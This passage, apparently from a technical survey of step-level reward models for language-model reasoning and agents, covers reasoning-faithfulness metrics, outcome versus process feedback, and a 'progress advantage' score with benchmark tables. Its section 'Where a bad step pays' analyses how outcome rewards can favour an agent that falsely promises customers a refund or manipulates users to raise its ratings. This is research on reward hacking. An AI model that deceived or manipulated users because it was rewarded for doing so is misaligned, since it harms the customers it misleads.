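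Yu and colleagues then trained the model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the direct version did about 5 points better on average. On the other tasks, the reasoning version did 18 points better.

Their result matters for step scores that come from outcomes, although they didn't train a step verifier. If the solver's answer doesn't depend on what it writes, the solver will succeed about as often after a false step as after a sound one. The success probability V then stays flat, the advantage of every step is close to zero, and rollouts give the false step the same label as its neighbours, even though a human annotator would mark it wrong. Phan and colleagues' models are an example, since they reached right answers without correcting the arithmetic mistakes in their written reasoning.

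Neither measure checks whether the steps are true. Reasoning that leads GPT-4o-mini to the same wrong answer twice counts as sufficient. A task can also have low CIR because it is easy to answer without reasoning. Most of the 40 tasks aren't mathematical, and CIR improved on some mathematical ones, such as advanced geometry.

The reasoning improved when Yu and colleagues supervised it directly. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had been close to zero, they fine-tuned the model on 64 explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.4 instead of 0.05, and SR was about 0.65 instead of below 0.1. Adding CIR or SR to the outcome reward also generally raised both measures and left accuracy about the same.

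### Where a bad step pays

In the cases above, a flawed step does not harm the outcome. Outside mathematics, a bad step can even improve it, as in Uesato and colleagues' example of an assistant that raises its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

In an invented case, a customer asks a support agent for a refund that the company doesn't give, and the chance of a good rating is 50%. It drops to 40% if the agent truthfully refuses and rises to 90% if the agent promises a refund that will never arrive. With the rating as the outcome label, the truthful step has an advantage of −0.1 and the lie has an advantage of +0.4. A verifier that estimated V perfectly would score the lie higher, and more data would only bring a verifier closer to that ranking. An arithmetic mistake, by contrast, usually lowers V, so a more accurate estimate of V makes the mistake easier to find.

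Uesato and colleagues recommend process-based feedback in such cases, with people rating each action on its merits. An agent could still influence what users will want later, but this wouldn't raise the action's reward, so training wouldn't favour it. Uesato and colleagues also note that a person evaluating intermediate steps can judge the steps themselves or defer to judgments of their outcomes. Rollout labels and log-ratio scores are based on outcomes, so they don't offer this protection, even though they score every step.

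One could instead keep the outcome measure and add a penalty whenever someone discovers manipulation. Uesato and colleagues object that this works only for manipulation people can detect, and it's hard to tell whether a system has changed its users' preferences. Judging steps directly has a drawback too, because the judges have to understand the work. In Uesato and colleagues' example of chip design, power use and area are easy to measure, but judging each design decision takes expert knowledge. They generally recommend using outcomes when there is a reliable and complete way to measure them, and judging the process otherwise.

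This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it couldn't be tested on grade-school mathematics. Annotators found incorrect steps in successful *AgentProcessBench* runs, which shows that outcomes can hide errors but not that the errors helped.

Zhang and colleagues tested CRM outside mathematics, on multiple-choice questions in biology, business, health, history and physics. When choosing among 64 solutions, it beat an ordinary PRM in all five subjects, by 2 to 6 points. But both verifiers were trained on step labels, and the test checked only whether the final answer was right, which a solver can guess.

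### Reading step scores from an agent that is already trained

Rollouts are often impractical for agents because an agent that has sent an email can't go back and try eight other continuations. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score that needs neither rollouts nor a trained verifier. The score compares a released model P, trained with reinforcement learning, to an earlier version R, such as the base model. The "progress advantage" of a token is β ln [P(token)/R(token)], the same formula as for a log-ratio verifier. A step's score combines the scores of its tokens.

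As in Rafailov and colleagues' analysis of DPO, the justification comes from a training objective that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from R. Let F(a) be the expected future reward, including later penalties, after the model writes token a. At each point, the best P maximises the average over tokens of F(a) − β ln [P(a)/R(a)]. The solution is

P(a) = R(a) exp(F(a)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives β ln [P(a)/R(a)] = F(a) − β ln Z. The last term is the value of the current situation, so the log-ratio is the token's advantage. F(a) already averages over whatever a user or tool might reply, so the result also holds when the environment is unpredictable.

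The derivation assumes that P is optimal and that R is the model used in the penalty. Outsiders can rarely check either assumption for a released model, and Oh and colleagues call the first "barely falsifiable". Many training algorithms have no explicit penalty and instead clip how much the solver can change. Oh and colleagues prove that a tight enough clip keeps P close to R. But P can be close to R without satisfying the exponential formula, and the clipping in PRIME, for example, compares the solver with its own version from before the latest update, not with the original model.

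The progress advantage also depends on the reward the developer used, so if that reward favoured false promises to customers, the progress advantage would too.

Oh and colleagues tested it by choosing among eight agent runs per task. "Greedy" is a single run in which the agent always picks the most likely token, and "best possible" counts a task as solved if any of the eight runs succeeded.

| Benchmark | Gemma 4B, greedy | Progress advantage | Best possible | Qwen 9B, greedy | Progress advantage | Best possible |
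|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling (BFCL) | 19.0 | 19.0 | 22.0 | 42.5 | 42.5 | 48.0 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | 32.0 | 45.0 | 53.0 | 21.0 | 42.0 | 49.0 |
| General tool use (AgentDojo) | 48.5 | 43.3 | 48.5 | 94.8 | 91.8 | 94.8 |
| Airline service (τ²-bench) | 34.0 | 48.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 | 72.0 | 78.0 |
| Average | 33.4 | 38.8 | 45.4 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 67.5 |

All the improvement over greedy runs comes from shopping and airline service. On AgentDojo, the progress advantage did worse than greedy, which already matched the best possible choice. The best of the trained PRMs in the comparison averaged 33.6% and 54.9%, but it was trained on multi-step reasoning data rather than on these tasks. Oh and colleagues picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which favours their method. However, they report that a single fixed rule still beat the baselines.

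They then measured how well the score predicted whether a run would succeed, using AUROC, the chance that a successful run scores higher than a failed one. On airline tasks, the AUROC was 0.72 to 0.87 across four models. On retail tasks, it was 0.66 to 0.72. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 did clearly better there by reading the runs and judging them directly, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for three of the four models.

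Oh and colleagues' closest test of individual steps used *Who & When*, a benchmark for identifying which step caused a multi-agent system to fail. They predicted that the lowest-scoring step was the cause. On the benchmark's hand-built systems, this performed nearly as well as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for the task, though they describe the task as notably hard for all the methods.

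To measure how much the choice of reference model matters, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model themselves on two puzzle games, so they knew the true reference. In Sokoban, where moves have predictable effects, they chose among 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Choosing by score with the true reference gave a successful attempt every time. With the base model as the reference, it did only 4.1 points better than a random choice. Using the average of the base and final models' weights as the reference closed about 60% of the gap. In FrozenLake, where one move in five goes wrong at random, all three references improved on a random choice by similar amounts but remained far from the best possible result.
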